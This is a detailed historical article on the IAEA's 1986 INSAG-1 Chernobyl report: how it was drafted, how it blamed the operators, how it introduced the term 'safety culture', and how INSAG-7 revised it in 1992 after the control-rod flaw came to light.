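# INSAG-1, the 1986 Chernobyl Review Report That Introduced the Term "Safety Culture"

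## The accident, the Vienna meeting and the writing of the report

INSAG-1 is the common name of the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, published in 1986 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy in Vienna. It describes the explosion that destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the IAEA's Director General, wrote the report in one week, straight after a meeting at which Soviet scientists explained the accident to specialists from the rest of the world. *The New INSAG*, a 2004 article in the IAEA Bulletin, describes the report as the world's first authoritative account of the accident. Readers now remember it for laying most of the blame on the plant's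 operators, a verdict INSAG revised in 1992, and for introducing the term "safety culture" without defining it.

### How the reactor worked

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor design cooled by boiling water. Like every power reactor, it ran on a chain reaction, in which uranium nuclei split and release heat and neutrons, and some of those neutrons split more nuclei. Slow neutrons are far better at splitting nuclei than fast ones. Most Western reactors use water to slow the neutrons, but an RBMK uses a stack of graphite blocks about 12 metres across and 7 metres high, with 1,661 vertical channels for the fuel. Pumps drive water up these channels, where the heat boils some of it, and the steam turns two turbogenerators. At full power Unit 4 produced 3,200 megawatts of heat, written 3,200 MW(th), and about 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

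Whether the chain reaction grows depends on *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*. It is zero when power is steady, positive when power rises and negative when power falls. In a reactor like this one, about half a per cent of the neutrons come from the decay of fission fragments and appear seconds late, which gives operators and machinery time to respond. If reactivity rises above that fraction, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply many times over within a second or two.

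Water also absorbs neutrons. When it turns to steam in an RBMK, the core loses an absorber but keeps its graphite, so more neutrons remain to split uranium and reactivity rises. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and the effect a positive void coefficient. The Soviet delegation brought a paper to Vienna, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), which put the coefficient at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each per cent of steam by volume at rated power. With nothing to offset it, a rise of 25 percentage points in steam volume would add 0.005 of reactivity, roughly equal to the delayed share of neutrons.

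Hotter fuel counteracts the void effect because it captures more neutrons without fission, which lowers reactivity. According to INSAG-1, the fuel effect is stronger at full power, but the void effect is stronger below about 20 per cent of full power, where a slight change in the mass of steam makes a large change in its volume. At these low levels, a small rise in power makes steam, which raises power further, and the reactor has to depend on its controls to stop the cycle. Operating rules restricted running below 700 MW(th).

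The reactor had 211 control rods of neutron-absorbing material, nearly all of which entered the core from above. In an emergency they moved at 0.4 metres a second at most, so a fully withdrawn rod needed about 17 seconds to cross the core. The Soviet paper acknowledged that this was slow but said that the large number of rods compensated for it. They could compensate only if enough of them were already partly inside the core, where a short movement absorbs a lot of neutrons. The operating reactivity margin is the control-rod absorption still inside the core, which engineers count in equivalent rods. INSAG reported that the rules required a margin of at least 30. When the margin is small, almost every rod is at the top, and a shutdown takes effect late.

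A trip is an automatic shutdown, triggered by a signal when, for instance, steam pressure leaves its permitted range, power rises too fast or both turbogenerators go offline. A scram, as the term is used here, is an emergency shutdown that an operator starts by hand, at Chernobyl with a button labelled AZ-5.

Early on 26 April, just before a planned maintenance shutdown, the crew of Unit 4 tested whether a turbine slowing to a stop could power the plant's pumps until the diesel generators took over. The reactor's power surged, and explosions destroyed the core and part of the building around it. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people from within about 30 kilometres of the plant.

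### From Moscow to Vienna

INSAG was then little more than a year old. In *New directions in nuclear safety*, Rosen, who directed the IAEA's Division of Nuclear Safety, dates its founding to early 1985 and describes 13 specialists from research, industry and regulation in a range of countries. Their job was to review the Agency's safety work and advise on its future direction, a different task from investigating an accident. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference* (2022) for the group, members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

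The IAEA had no presence of its own at Chernobyl and depended on what the Soviet government chose to tell it, which in the first days was little. Radio Moscow was still calling the damage "insignificant" when the Soviet government invited Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, to hear an explanation, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Soviets*. Blix was in Moscow on 9 May, where the Soviet side said it was willing to give the Agency information about the accident. On 21 May the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decided to call a meeting of experts. It wanted the results, with recommendations, before its September meetings.

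The Soviet report came out in Russian on 15 August. Four days later, the executive director of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff told the commissioners in a memo, *Soviet Report on the Chernobyl Accident* (Stello, 1986), that a hurried American translation had just arrived and that the IAEA's official English version was due at the end of the week. The meeting opened the following Monday, so most delegates who read no Russian could have had the text for only a few days.

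More than 500 experts from 62 countries and 21 international organisations attended the meeting from 25 to 29 August. John Gittus (1986), a British participant, wrote in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* that the audience was split between two rooms, one following by closed-circuit television, and that a crowd of TV crews came for the first speech. Blix told the delegates that nobody would ask them to endorse any resolutions. The IAEA secretariat and INSAG would write a factual report in the week after the meeting. The chairman, Rudolf Rometsch, a Swiss nuclear scientist and former deputy head of the Agency, named three objectives: to understand the lessons of Chernobyl, to apply them at home where relevant, and to help future collaboration on safety. The objectives did not include an independent inquiry into what had happened.

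### The Soviet presentation

Valery Legasov, a chemist from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, led a delegation of 28 specialists, according to Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Won't Scrap Atomic Energy Plans* that he called the accident a disaster for Soviet citizens and made clear that his country would keep building nuclear plants. According to Gittus's notes, he also promised complete openness to suggestions about decontamination and limiting the damage. The Soviet experts then described the reactor's design, the course of the accident, the release of radioactivity and the medical response. The audience responded with hundreds of written questions, most of them requests for more detail and numbers.

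Legasov spoke more freely than many had expected. He said that Moscow at first heard that the operators had the reactor under control, when it had already been destroyed. He also criticised the reactor's designers for what he called "a tremendous psychological mistake", a phrase that The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* reported to a wider public. He explained that the designers had not foreseen that a crew might combine errors with deliberate breaches of the safety rules, so they had not built in protection against it. He compared the crew to an airline pilot who starts trying out the doors in mid-flight.

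The remark is an odd admission because it faults the designers only for trusting the operators too much, which keeps the focus on the operators. Legasov and the Soviet paper did list shortcomings in the reactor itself, the positive void coefficient first among them, but Western specialists already knew about it. British engineers had examined reactors of the Chernobyl type in the mid-1970s and rejected them because they were prone to sudden bursts of power, as the Los Angeles Times recalled in *Chernobyl Post-Mortem*, an editorial it ran during the meeting.

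The Soviet paper drew on the conclusions that a government commission had given the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, seven weeks before the Vienna meeting. In the notes of that session, the CPSU Politburo's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the commission's chairman says the staff's mistakes were the key cause and the design flaws made them catastrophic. Delegates in Vienna heard much the same ranking. They did not hear that the control rods could at first add to the reactivity they were supposed to remove, a flaw the chairman had described to the Politburo with Legasov in the room.

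Most of the audience left impressed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain* found a "mood of self-congratulation" on the last day. It reported that the experts believed the Soviet sequence of events but were still bothered by how operators could have abused the procedures so grossly, and by whether the planned modifications would bring the remaining RBMKs up to the standards of other countries. The Los Angeles editorial was more critical, arguing that the Soviets had tried to put nearly all the blame on the operators and that Western experts at the meeting "are not buying that".

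Both reactions make sense. The presentation was far more open than the broadcasts of early May, and INSAG thanked the Soviet experts for being frank. But their openness about many things was only weak evidence that they had disclosed everything, and the delegates had no other source to check their account against.

### A week of drafting

INSAG and its helpers worked on the report from 30 August to 5 September. Eleven experts from eight countries drafted the technical parts, and INSAG reviewed them. The IAEA had picked the experts in consultation with INSAG's chairman, A.P. Vuorinen of Finland. Gittus, who directed the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, dated his own report on the meeting 31 August, when the official drafting had barely begun.

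Soviet experts stayed on in Vienna for clarification and discussion. INSAG-1 lists nine of them as participants, and four (V.F. Demin, L.A. Il'in, A.K. Kalugin and O.A. Pavlovski) had belonged to the team that prepared the Soviet paper. So had A.A. Abagyan, who is listed on INSAG's side as an associated expert. This arrangement was open, and it was a sensible way to get the details of a meeting summary right, but it meant that some of the people who supplied the evidence also helped to assess it. In its catalogue entry for the printed *Summary Report* (1986), the IAEA even calls it an "agreed report" that the Soviet team and INSAG prepared jointly, whereas INSAG's introduction claims overall responsibility for INSAG alone.

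INSAG-1 draws on the Soviet working documents and on what the Soviet experts added in their talks and in the working groups. Some of this material came from instrument records at the plant. But from about 01:19 on the night of the accident, a little over four minutes before the end, much of the narrative rests on calculations from a Soviet computer model. The model produced the report's best-known number, a power peak of 100 times the normal maximum. In Section V, INSAG proposed many more runs, with different plant data and different operator actions, to find out how much each action had mattered.

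Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, has since described the position that Legasov set out in Vienna as the basis of INSAG-1. In Section I.4, INSAG-1 itself describes the Soviet sequence of events as a plausible explanation and adds that "no attempt has been made to find alternative explanations". It calls its conclusions provisional, in the heading of Section VI and elsewhere, and states that it would be surprising if a report issued so quickly, with so many questions unsettled, were "found to be correct in every detail".

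That last caveat is the most important. In Section VI INSAG judged the Soviet account "entirely plausible" because it fitted what engineers would expect of such a reactor "under the factual conditions described". This test will expose an account that contradicts itself or breaks the laws of physics, but it is much weaker against one that is coherent but incomplete, because the Soviet side supplied the conditions. INSAG had a week to write and no separate evidence from the plant, so it probably could not have run a better test, and it told readers which test it had used.

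In his foreword, Blix acknowledged that further assessments would come, but he called the report a solid basis for action that "need not and should not wait" for them, and an important frame of reference for thinking about the accident. The Agency's secretariat drew on INSAG's recommendations in drafting proposals for a larger safety programme. On 22 September the Board took note of the report and asked Blix to pass it to a special session of the General Conference, the assembly of all IAEA member states. The session opened two days later, just under five months after the explosion, with INSAG-1 among its papers.

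## What INSAG-1 concluded, and what it meant by "safety culture"

### The accident as INSAG told it

Section I of INSAG-1 describes the accident twice, first for general readers and then for specialists, with a table of events timed to the second. In the turbine test, electrical engineers wanted to show that a new voltage regulator would keep an emergency cooling pump running for 40 to 50 seconds. Earlier tests had failed because the voltage fell too quickly. The main circulating pumps, which push water through the core, would stand in for the emergency pump. The organisers considered the test purely electrical, so electrical specialists directed it, and the station's staff went ahead without formal approval from their own safety group.

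The plan was to reduce the reactor's power to between 700 and 1,000 MW(th) and then shut off the steam. The crew began reducing power at 01:00 on 25 April and reached half power soon after midday. At 14:00 they isolated the emergency core cooling system so that it would not start up during the test. The grid's dispatcher then asked them to stop reducing power, and they could not continue for about nine hours. At 00:28 on 26 April an operator switching between two automatic power controllers failed to enter the command to hold power steady. Output collapsed to 30 MW(th), about 1 per cent of full power. By 01:00 the crew had raised it to only 200 MW(th), and they had to pull many control rods out of the core to do so.

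At 01:03 and 01:07 the crew started the fourth pump in each of the two cooling loops, as planned. At such low power the pumps moved more water than the rules allowed, and the crew had trouble controlling the pressure and water level in the steam drums, the vessels that separate steam from water. At about 01:19 they blocked the trips connected to those two readings so that a fluctuation would not end the test. They also raised the flow of feedwater, the water returning from the turbines, to more than three times its balanced rate. The cooler water suppressed the boiling until, by the Soviet calculation, the core held no steam. The loss of steam lowered reactivity, so the automatic system and the crew withdrew still more rods to keep the reactor running. The core was now full of water, and any return of boiling would add reactivity with few rods in place to counter it.

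Shortly before 01:22 the operator cut the feedwater sharply, and warmer water began to reach the core. At 01:22:30 the plant's computer printed the position of every rod. The printout showed an operating reactivity margin of about 15 rods, half the permitted minimum. INSAG thought the operator should have shut the reactor down at once.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the crew closed the valve that fed steam to the turbine. They had blocked the automatic shutdown that this would have triggered, because they wanted to be able to repeat the test. Four of the eight main pumps were drawing power from the slowing generator, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. Automatic rods moved in to compensate but could not keep up, and power began to climb at about 01:23:30. At 01:23:40 the shift foreman ordered a shutdown and an operator pressed the AZ-5 button. According to the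 Soviet model, power passed 530 megawatts within three seconds and reached 100 times full power within four. The fuel broke into fragments that turned the surrounding water to steam. The pressure lifted the 1,000-tonne plate above the core and tore open every fuel channel. A second explosion followed two or three seconds later. INSAG could not tell whether hydrogen or another power surge had caused it.

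INSAG said the shutdown failed because almost all the rods were at the top and could not enter fast enough. The rods' speed supports this, since a rod at full speed would have travelled only 1.6 metres in those four seconds. But the explanation leaves out the positive scram effect, an undisclosed flaw that made the rods add reactivity at first.

### The charges against the crew

INSAG did not treat all the crew's actions as equally serious. Scattered through the narrative and the table of events are judgements on how much each one mattered:

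| What the crew did | INSAG's judgement in 1986 |
|---|---|
| Isolated the emergency core cooling system | Breach of a safety principle, with no part in the destruction of the core |
| Continued the test at 200 MW(th) | Major violation, but not enough by itself to cause the accident |
| Ran the extra pumps above their flow limits | Violation that made the cooling system hard to control |
| Blocked the trips on steam-drum level and pressure | Serious violation |
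| Carried on after the printout | Failure to carry out a shutdown that was already due |
| Blocked the trip on the loss of both turbine generators | Key violation; this trip would have saved the reactor |

INSAG had already called errors and violations of procedure the major factors in Section I.1, where it described the violations as "wilful". It treated the plant's design as having made the consequences of these errors worse. In Section I.4, three of the headings under "main contributing factors" covered the crew's disabling of the automatic trips, operation at unacceptably low power, and decision to go on with the test. A fourth covered the interaction with the plant's design.

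INSAG based this ranking on the trips, arguing that if they had been connected, the emergency rods would have ended the surge "regardless of all other circumstances". The argument is reasonable, since power was still steady when the test began and the rods would have had more time than they had 36 seconds later. But it holds only if the rods reduce reactivity as soon as they start entering the core, and the positive scram effect put that in doubt.

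Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who later led a Soviet inquiry into the accident, complained to Nuclear Engineering International that the Soviet delegation had made a great deal of the emergency cooling system's disconnection, even though it had no causal link to the disaster. INSAG agreed that the disconnection did not contribute to the accident, but kept it in its account because it thought the failure to reconnect the system during the nine-hour delay reflected the staff's attitude to violating procedures.

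INSAG thought the three headings had attitude in common. It wrote that they had "a rather similar flavour" and attributed them to an urge to get the test done and to overconfidence after a long run without trouble at Unit 4, which had been the most successful reactor of its type.

### The case against the design

INSAG criticized the reactor more than the report's reputation suggests. Under the fourth heading it named the positive void coefficient and wrote that a reactor with this property needs a shutdown system fast and strong enough to overcome the most reactivity that boiling can add in any accident the designers plan for. In Section VI it went further, writing that automatic safety systems must act as soon as a plant is in serious danger and that Chernobyl's shutdown system had not met this requirement. The Executive Summary explains that when the designers planned the protection system,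 they trusted operators more than automatic circuits, which they assumed to be less reliable. INSAG credited them with later improvements, some prompted by the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but found that the plant still depended heavily on its operators acting correctly.

The first lesson in Section I.6 is that designers must make plants "as far as possible invulnerable to operator error", and just as resistant to staff who deliberately break the safety rules. INSAG thus made designers responsible for foreseeing such a crew, which weakens Legasov's plea in Vienna that they had not foreseen one. INSAG added in Section VI that automatic protection should be difficult to bypass, and that ordinary operation should give nobody a reason to bypass it.

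The Soviet side had promised changes along these lines. Limit switches would keep every rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core, a total of 70 to 80 rods would be in the core, and extra shutdown protection would prevent the reactor from running below 700 MW(th). Fixed absorbers and more enriched fuel would later reduce the void effect, and engineers were studying options for a faster shutdown system. INSAG endorsed the goal but would not confirm that the changes were enough to reach it.

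"Operator-centred" is therefore a fair description of INSAG's verdict on causes, but it describes its lessons poorly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Legasov and INSAG held that only flagrant violations could have turned the design's drawbacks into a disaster. INSAG's ranking supports that reading, as does its assurance that reactors with a positive void coefficient can run safely if designers take enough care over control and shutdown. INSAG also faulted the plant's management for a badly prepared procedure and missing approvals, but it assigned no share of the cause to the ministries or the regulator. It criticised the design without asking who had known about its faults.

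### Four uses of an undefined term

INSAG used the term "safety culture" four times, in three passages, and put it in quotation marks each time. The word "culture" appears twice elsewhere in the 140-page report, once referring to national cultures and once, in the medical section, to laboratory-grown white blood cells.

The fullest of the three passages is Section VI.A.2, whose heading states the need for a "safety culture" in all operating nuclear power plants. INSAG wrote there that the root cause of the accident lay in "the so-called 'human element'", another phrase it did not explain, and so recommended three lines of action. Operators should be trained to understand the reactor well, with simulators that reproduce severe accidents realistically. People inside and outside the utility should audit its work, mainly to prevent the complacency that comes with routine. Everyone at the plant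 should always be aware that any deviation from procedure may affect safety.

INSAG then reached what it called its vital conclusion, that one senior member of the operating staff should have complete authority and responsibility for the plant's safety. It was responding to a test that electrical specialists had directed with little thought for the reactor. Similarly, lesson (c) in Section I.6 allows specialists to initiate unusual work and plan its details, but requires the plant's management to answer for its safety and someone with a broad understanding of the plant to assess the plan. This remedy is limited because a senior operator with complete authority could feel the same urge to finish the test that, by INSAG's account, had overridden plain warnings.

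The section introduces "safety culture" here as an addition to authority and rules. INSAG wrote that plants must supplement properly reviewed procedures by creating and maintaining a "nuclear safety culture", which it described as "a reinforcement process" to be used alongside the necessary disciplinary measures. Conclusion 5 of the Executive Summary has almost the same wording. INSAG did not explain in either passage what the process reinforces, or how.

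In Section V, INSAG listed questions for further study, including how plants win their operators' support for established procedures. It referred to "the human need for positive re-enforcement of good performance" in addition to discipline, and thought that the most successful methods might differ between national cultures. Given this passage, "reinforcement" probably has its ordinary psychological sense of encouraging good conduct by rewarding or recognising it. Operators would follow the rules partly to avoid punishment and partly to gain approval.

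The last of the three passages, recommendation VII.A.2(3), describes safety culture as a result of training and guidance, whereas Section VI describes it as a process that works alongside discipline. In the recommendation, INSAG asked the IAEA to promote exchanges of experience, write more guidelines and help with the qualification, education and training of operators "so as to create a 'safety culture' in nuclear power plant operation". It also suggested that the Agency consider a voluntary international system for accrediting training programmes.

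INSAG-1 did not define "safety culture". INSAG first defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), and the Director General acknowledged in the foreword that the term's meaning had remained open to interpretation. The closest INSAG-1 comes to a definition is lesson (d) in Section I.6, which does not contain the term. According to that lesson, plants ultimately have to rely on their staff to follow procedures, and this requires "an appropriate atmosphere giving the right balance between performance pressures and safety". In such an atmosphere, people check the quality of safety practices and see the tedious and demanding ones as a benefit rather than a hindrance.

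The lesson is clearer than anything INSAG wrote under the name "safety culture", and it covers the pressure to get work done, which the three passages that use the term leave out. Managers have more control over that pressure than operators do. The two ideas may be in different sections because the invited experts drafted the technical parts, while Section VI contains INSAG's own conclusions. That is a guess based on the division of labour, and INSAG-1 has no cross-reference between the two passages.

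These passages give "safety culture" a fairly narrow first meaning. It applies to operating plants and mostly concerns whether staff understand and follow their procedures. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, a review of writing on the subject, argued that talk of safety culture often puts responsibility on the workers with the least authority. The 1986 wording is open to that objection. The call for outside auditing and the remark about performance pressure are the main points against the objection, but neither extends the term to the people who design reactors or order them built.

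### Who coined it

The IAEA has long credited INSAG with the term. According to the 1991 foreword, it was "first introduced" in the report on Chernobyl, and the IAEA's *Developing safety culture in nuclear activities* (1998) repeats the attribution. A summary of a 1995 conference in Vienna, *Safety culture in nuclear installations*, also dates the concept's first use to 1986 but adds that some of its elements are older.

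The phrase was in print before that. Silbey searched three databases of news, scholarship and engineering literature from 1945 to 2008 and found nothing before 1980. The first use came in December 1984, after gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. John Holtzman, a spokesman for the American chemical industry's trade association, told a reporter about "the differences in 'safety culture' between the US and other countries". He meant that Americans cared about safety, as campaigns for seat belts showed, and that a country in a hurry to develop might accept more risk. That explanation became hard to defend eight months later, when a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Inspectors found hundreds of longstanding violations there.

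INSAG therefore did not coin the phrase. The IAEA can still claim to have introduced it as a professional term, because Silbey found no earlier use in professional or scholarly writing, though a database search can miss things. There is no evidence either way on whether anyone on INSAG had seen Holtzman's remark. Holtzman used the phrase to describe a trait of nations, while INSAG used it for something that every nuclear plant, in any country, could set out to create.

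"Safety climate" is an older term than "safety culture" and has a different meaning. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced it in *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980), a study of 20 Israeli factories. Zohar gave workers a questionnaire about how they saw safety in their workplace, including how seriously they thought management took it, and treated the perceptions they shared as the factory's climate at that moment. Later writers have often treated the two terms as the same, and Silbey judged that the many attempts to separate them had added very little to theory. In 1986 they were easy to tell apart, because INSAG did not cite Zohar and proposed no way of measuring whether a plant had a safety culture.

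## The term defined and the account revised, 1988 to 1992

### From a phrase to a definition

In 1988, INSAG-3, *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants*, made safety culture a fundamental management principle and applied the term to the "personal dedication and accountability" of everyone whose work affects the safety of a nuclear plant. This was broader than the 1986 usage because it included designers and inspectors. But INSAG-3 mostly described states of mind, such as a questioning attitude, and readers wanted to know how to tell whether people at a particular plant had them.

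The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4), published in February 1991, defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that safety issues at nuclear plants get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance calls for.

The two halves of this definition conflict slightly. "Overriding priority" suggests that safety always comes first, while attention in proportion to significance allows a minor issue to get minor attention. They are compatible if the overriding priority is the duty to judge how much each issue matters and act accordingly. INSAG gave no method for making that judgment. Silbey quotes Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants in detail and called this step "the crux of the quandary". It was central at Chernobyl, where the crew did not know what a low reactivity margin could do.

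INSAG divided safety culture into two components. The first is a framework that policy-makers and managers have to supply. Governments pass the laws and give regulators enough money, staff and independence. Companies publish a safety policy that can override production schedules, and set up internal units to check on safety and report to senior management. Managers define who is responsible for what, train people to understand the consequences of mistakes, and avoid bonuses based on output alone. The second is the response of individuals. INSAG wanted them to have a questioning attitude, take a careful approach and communicate well, so that they would stop and think when something unexpected happened.

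Since nobody can inspect an attitude, INSAG proposed to judge it by its tangible effects, such as the number of overdue repairs or whether a board of directors discusses safety at its meetings. INSAG-4 has an appendix of 143 questions for this purpose. One is what an operator would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake. INSAG did not want yes-or-no answers, because it expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already". Of the questions, 105 concern the companies that operate plants and only 8 concern design organisations, which is an odd balance given that INSAG was about to publish a report that put more weight on the reactor's design as a cause of the Chernobyl accident.

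In 1986 INSAG had put safety culture alongside "necessary disciplinary measures". By 1991 it was warier of discipline and wanted managers to treat errors mainly as something to learn from. They were to punish only repeated failings or gross negligence, and even then not in a way that would lead people to hide their mistakes.

### How a shutdown could add reactivity

INSAG published its revised account of the accident in November 1992 as the IAEA report *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7). Two Soviet reports appear as annexes. One is by a commission that the Soviet safety regulator set up in 1990 under Nikolai Steinberg (spelled "Shteynberg" by the IAEA). The other is by a working group under A.A. Abagyan, who had been an associated expert on INSAG-1.

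The revision began in late 1986, when some analysts tried to reproduce the power surge from the data the Soviet delegation had supplied and found that boiling alone did not easily account for it. They looked for a second source of reactivity, and some Western groups suggested the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987.

Most of the rods had an upper section that absorbed neutrons and a length of graphite, called a displacer, that hung below it on a telescopic link. The displacer kept water out of the channel when the operators pulled the absorber up. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer increased the effect each rod could have on the chain reaction.

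The graphite displacer was shorter than the 7-metre core. With a rod at its upper limit, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. When a scram sent the rod down, its absorber began to enter the core at the top, but the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Water absorbs neutrons, so reactivity rose in the lower part of the core. At the rods' top speed, the graphite would have taken about three seconds to push all the water out.

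How much this mattered depended on how power was distributed in the core. After the long period at reduced power, the middle of Unit 4's core held a lot of xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, and the upper and lower halves were running almost as separate reactors. According to Steinberg's commission, a layer of an RBMK core between 0.7 and 2 metres deep could sustain a chain reaction by itself, depending on its condition. Power could therefore rise uncontrollably at the bottom of the core while the rods were suppressing it at the top. The heat would then boil more water, and the positive void coefficient would spread the surge to the rest of the core.

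The effect of a scram also depended on how many rods were at the top. Calculations the commission cited show that with an operating reactivity margin of about 30 rods, a scram reduced reactivity strongly. With 15 rods, it removed less than the delayed-neutron fraction in the first six seconds. With seven, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. Engineers later calculated that the margin was eight rods at 01:22:30, just before the test.

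Steinberg's commission concluded that pressing the AZ-5 button started the accident. It found no rise in power during the test before then, whereas INSAG-1 reported that power was rising ten seconds earlier. The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button. It also cited a 1986 study in which the Kurchatov Institute compared 13 possible explanations with the plant's records and found that only the rod effect fit. The institute that had designed the reactor disagreed, calculating that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and that something else must have contributed.

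INSAG was more cautious than the commission. It called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", thought the truth might never be known for certain, and argued that this did not matter because the flaw could have caused the accident. That is a good argument for fixing the reactor but less satisfactory as a judgement of the crew, because if pressing the shutdown button set off the surge, the operator destroyed the reactor by trying to shut it down.

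### Who knew about the rods

Engineers had measured the effect in late 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to the commission, they also found it at Chernobyl Unit 4. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes to the rods, but did not make them. He also recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. The plants never adopted this rule, and the commission thought it too weak anyway, since it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. INSAG called the long failure to remove a known flaw "reprehensible" and attributed the inaction to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

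Soviet investigators had the explanation almost at once. V.P. Volkov, who led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to his director on 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, and to the country's leaders on 9 May. He blamed the design of the core and the rods, not the staff. At the end of May, a group of power ministry experts that included Abagyan listed the "fundamentally faulty design" of the rods among the causes.

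So at least one of the experts who helped INSAG with its first report already knew about the control rod flaw that the report left out. He evidently did not tell INSAG, which wrote in 1992 that INSAG-1 would have been different if someone had revealed the rods' features at the Vienna meeting. INSAG-1's drafters had relied on Soviet colleagues to correct their mistakes, but those colleagues did not correct the most important one.

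### The charges one by one

INSAG went back over its 1986 charges against the crew, and few survived unchanged.

| Charge in INSAG-1 | Finding in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
| An operator's error let power collapse to 30 MW(th) | Apparently no operator error as such; the cause is unknown |
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 MW(th), against the rules | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
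| They switched off the emergency core cooling system | The rules allowed this with the chief engineer's approval, which they had. It did not affect the accident, but leaving the system off for about 11 hours at half power showed a poor safety culture |
| They blocked the trip on the loss of both turbine generators | Procedures required this at low power. The trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
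| They blocked the steam-drum trips | The water-level trip still worked, though at a lower setting than the rules required. The commission found no fault with the change to the pressure setting |
| They ran all eight main pumps with excessive flow | No document prohibited using eight pumps, but some flow rates broke the rules |
| They let the reactivity margin fall too low | Confirmed, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised, but the operator probably did not know the figure |

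The finding on the turbine trip undid the most serious charge. INSAG had expected that this trip would have saved the reactor, but it would have sent the same rods into the core from much the same positions, 36 seconds earlier.

The 700 MW(th) rule had come from remarks that Soviet experts made during the week of drafting. The plant's written procedures set no such minimum. For some grid disturbances, they even required the crew to reduce reactor power to between 200 and 300 MW(th), with no limit on how long it could stay there.

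INSAG-1 was also wrong about the reactivity margin, in ways that made the crew look worse. It gave the minimum as 30 rods, but that limit dates from after the accident. At the time of the accident, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to go below 26 rods and had to shut down the reactor below 15. INSAG-1 also reported that the operator continued despite a printout showing that the margin was too low. According to Steinberg's commission, nobody in the control room had that result. The computer had stored the readings on magnetic tape, and staff at the Smolensk plant used them to calculate the margin after the accident.

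The crew could not easily have checked the reactivity margin. The instruments that measured it were about 50 metres from the control desk, and each reading took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators thought of the margin as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core. They did not know that a low margin made the void coefficient worse and could cause a scram to produce a power surge.

INSAG still thought the crew had acted badly. When they could not restore power to the planned 700 MW(th), they changed the test on the spot and went ahead at 200 MW(th), with the reactor in a state that nobody had analysed. INSAG considered this their most reprehensible act. It wrote that they "did not stop and think"; stopping to think was a habit it had recommended the year before in INSAG-4. It also held that, with nearly all the rods withdrawn, emergency protection would have been compromised even if the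 rods had been soundly designed.

INSAG said that it was not retracting INSAG-1. It said that it had shifted the balance of blame towards the design, and that anything it had not expressly changed still stood. This position is defensible for the lessons about design and training, which the new evidence strengthened. It is harder to defend for the account of the accident itself, since much of the table above consists of corrections.

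### A charge against the whole industry

INSAG now wrote that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture", and that the deficiency had affected the organisations that designed, built and regulated Soviet reactors as much as those that ran them. The evidence is in the annexed report by Steinberg's commission, which compared the reactor with the Soviet safety regulations in force when Unit 4 was designed. The regulations required designers to list every departure from the rules and get the regulator's approval. The commission found many departures but no such list. It traced the large positive void coefficient to a wish to burn the fuel for longer, which made the plant more economical. It also quoted design documents that rejected a rapid shutdown in most emergencies because an abrupt loss of power would disturb the grid.

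The regulator was in a poor position to object because, until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery, which was also responsible for the reactor's design. Operators also did not learn from each other's accidents. In 1975, an accident at Leningrad damaged the fuel in a reactor of the same type. Some specialists now see it as a precursor of Chernobyl, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know its cause.

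INSAG presented all this as a continuation of its earlier work. It wrote in INSAG-7 that criticism of a lack of safety culture "was a major component of INSAG-1". The 1986 text does not support this, because INSAG used the term there only for something that plants ought to create. INSAG did criticise the crew's attitudes at length in 1986, and the claim is fair if it means only that. But in 1992 INSAG was using the term for the whole system of laws, regulators and designers, and it admitted a page later that INSAG-1 had said little about any of that. It was applying its 1991 definition to a report that had used the term more narrowly.

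### Was the design alone to blame?

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought that INSAG was still unfair to the operators and that the design alone was to blame. He told INSAG that power had collapsed to 30 MW(th) because the control system was not working properly. INSAG also received comments from people it did not name, who argued that it was acceptable to run the test at 200 MW(th) because nothing prohibited it.

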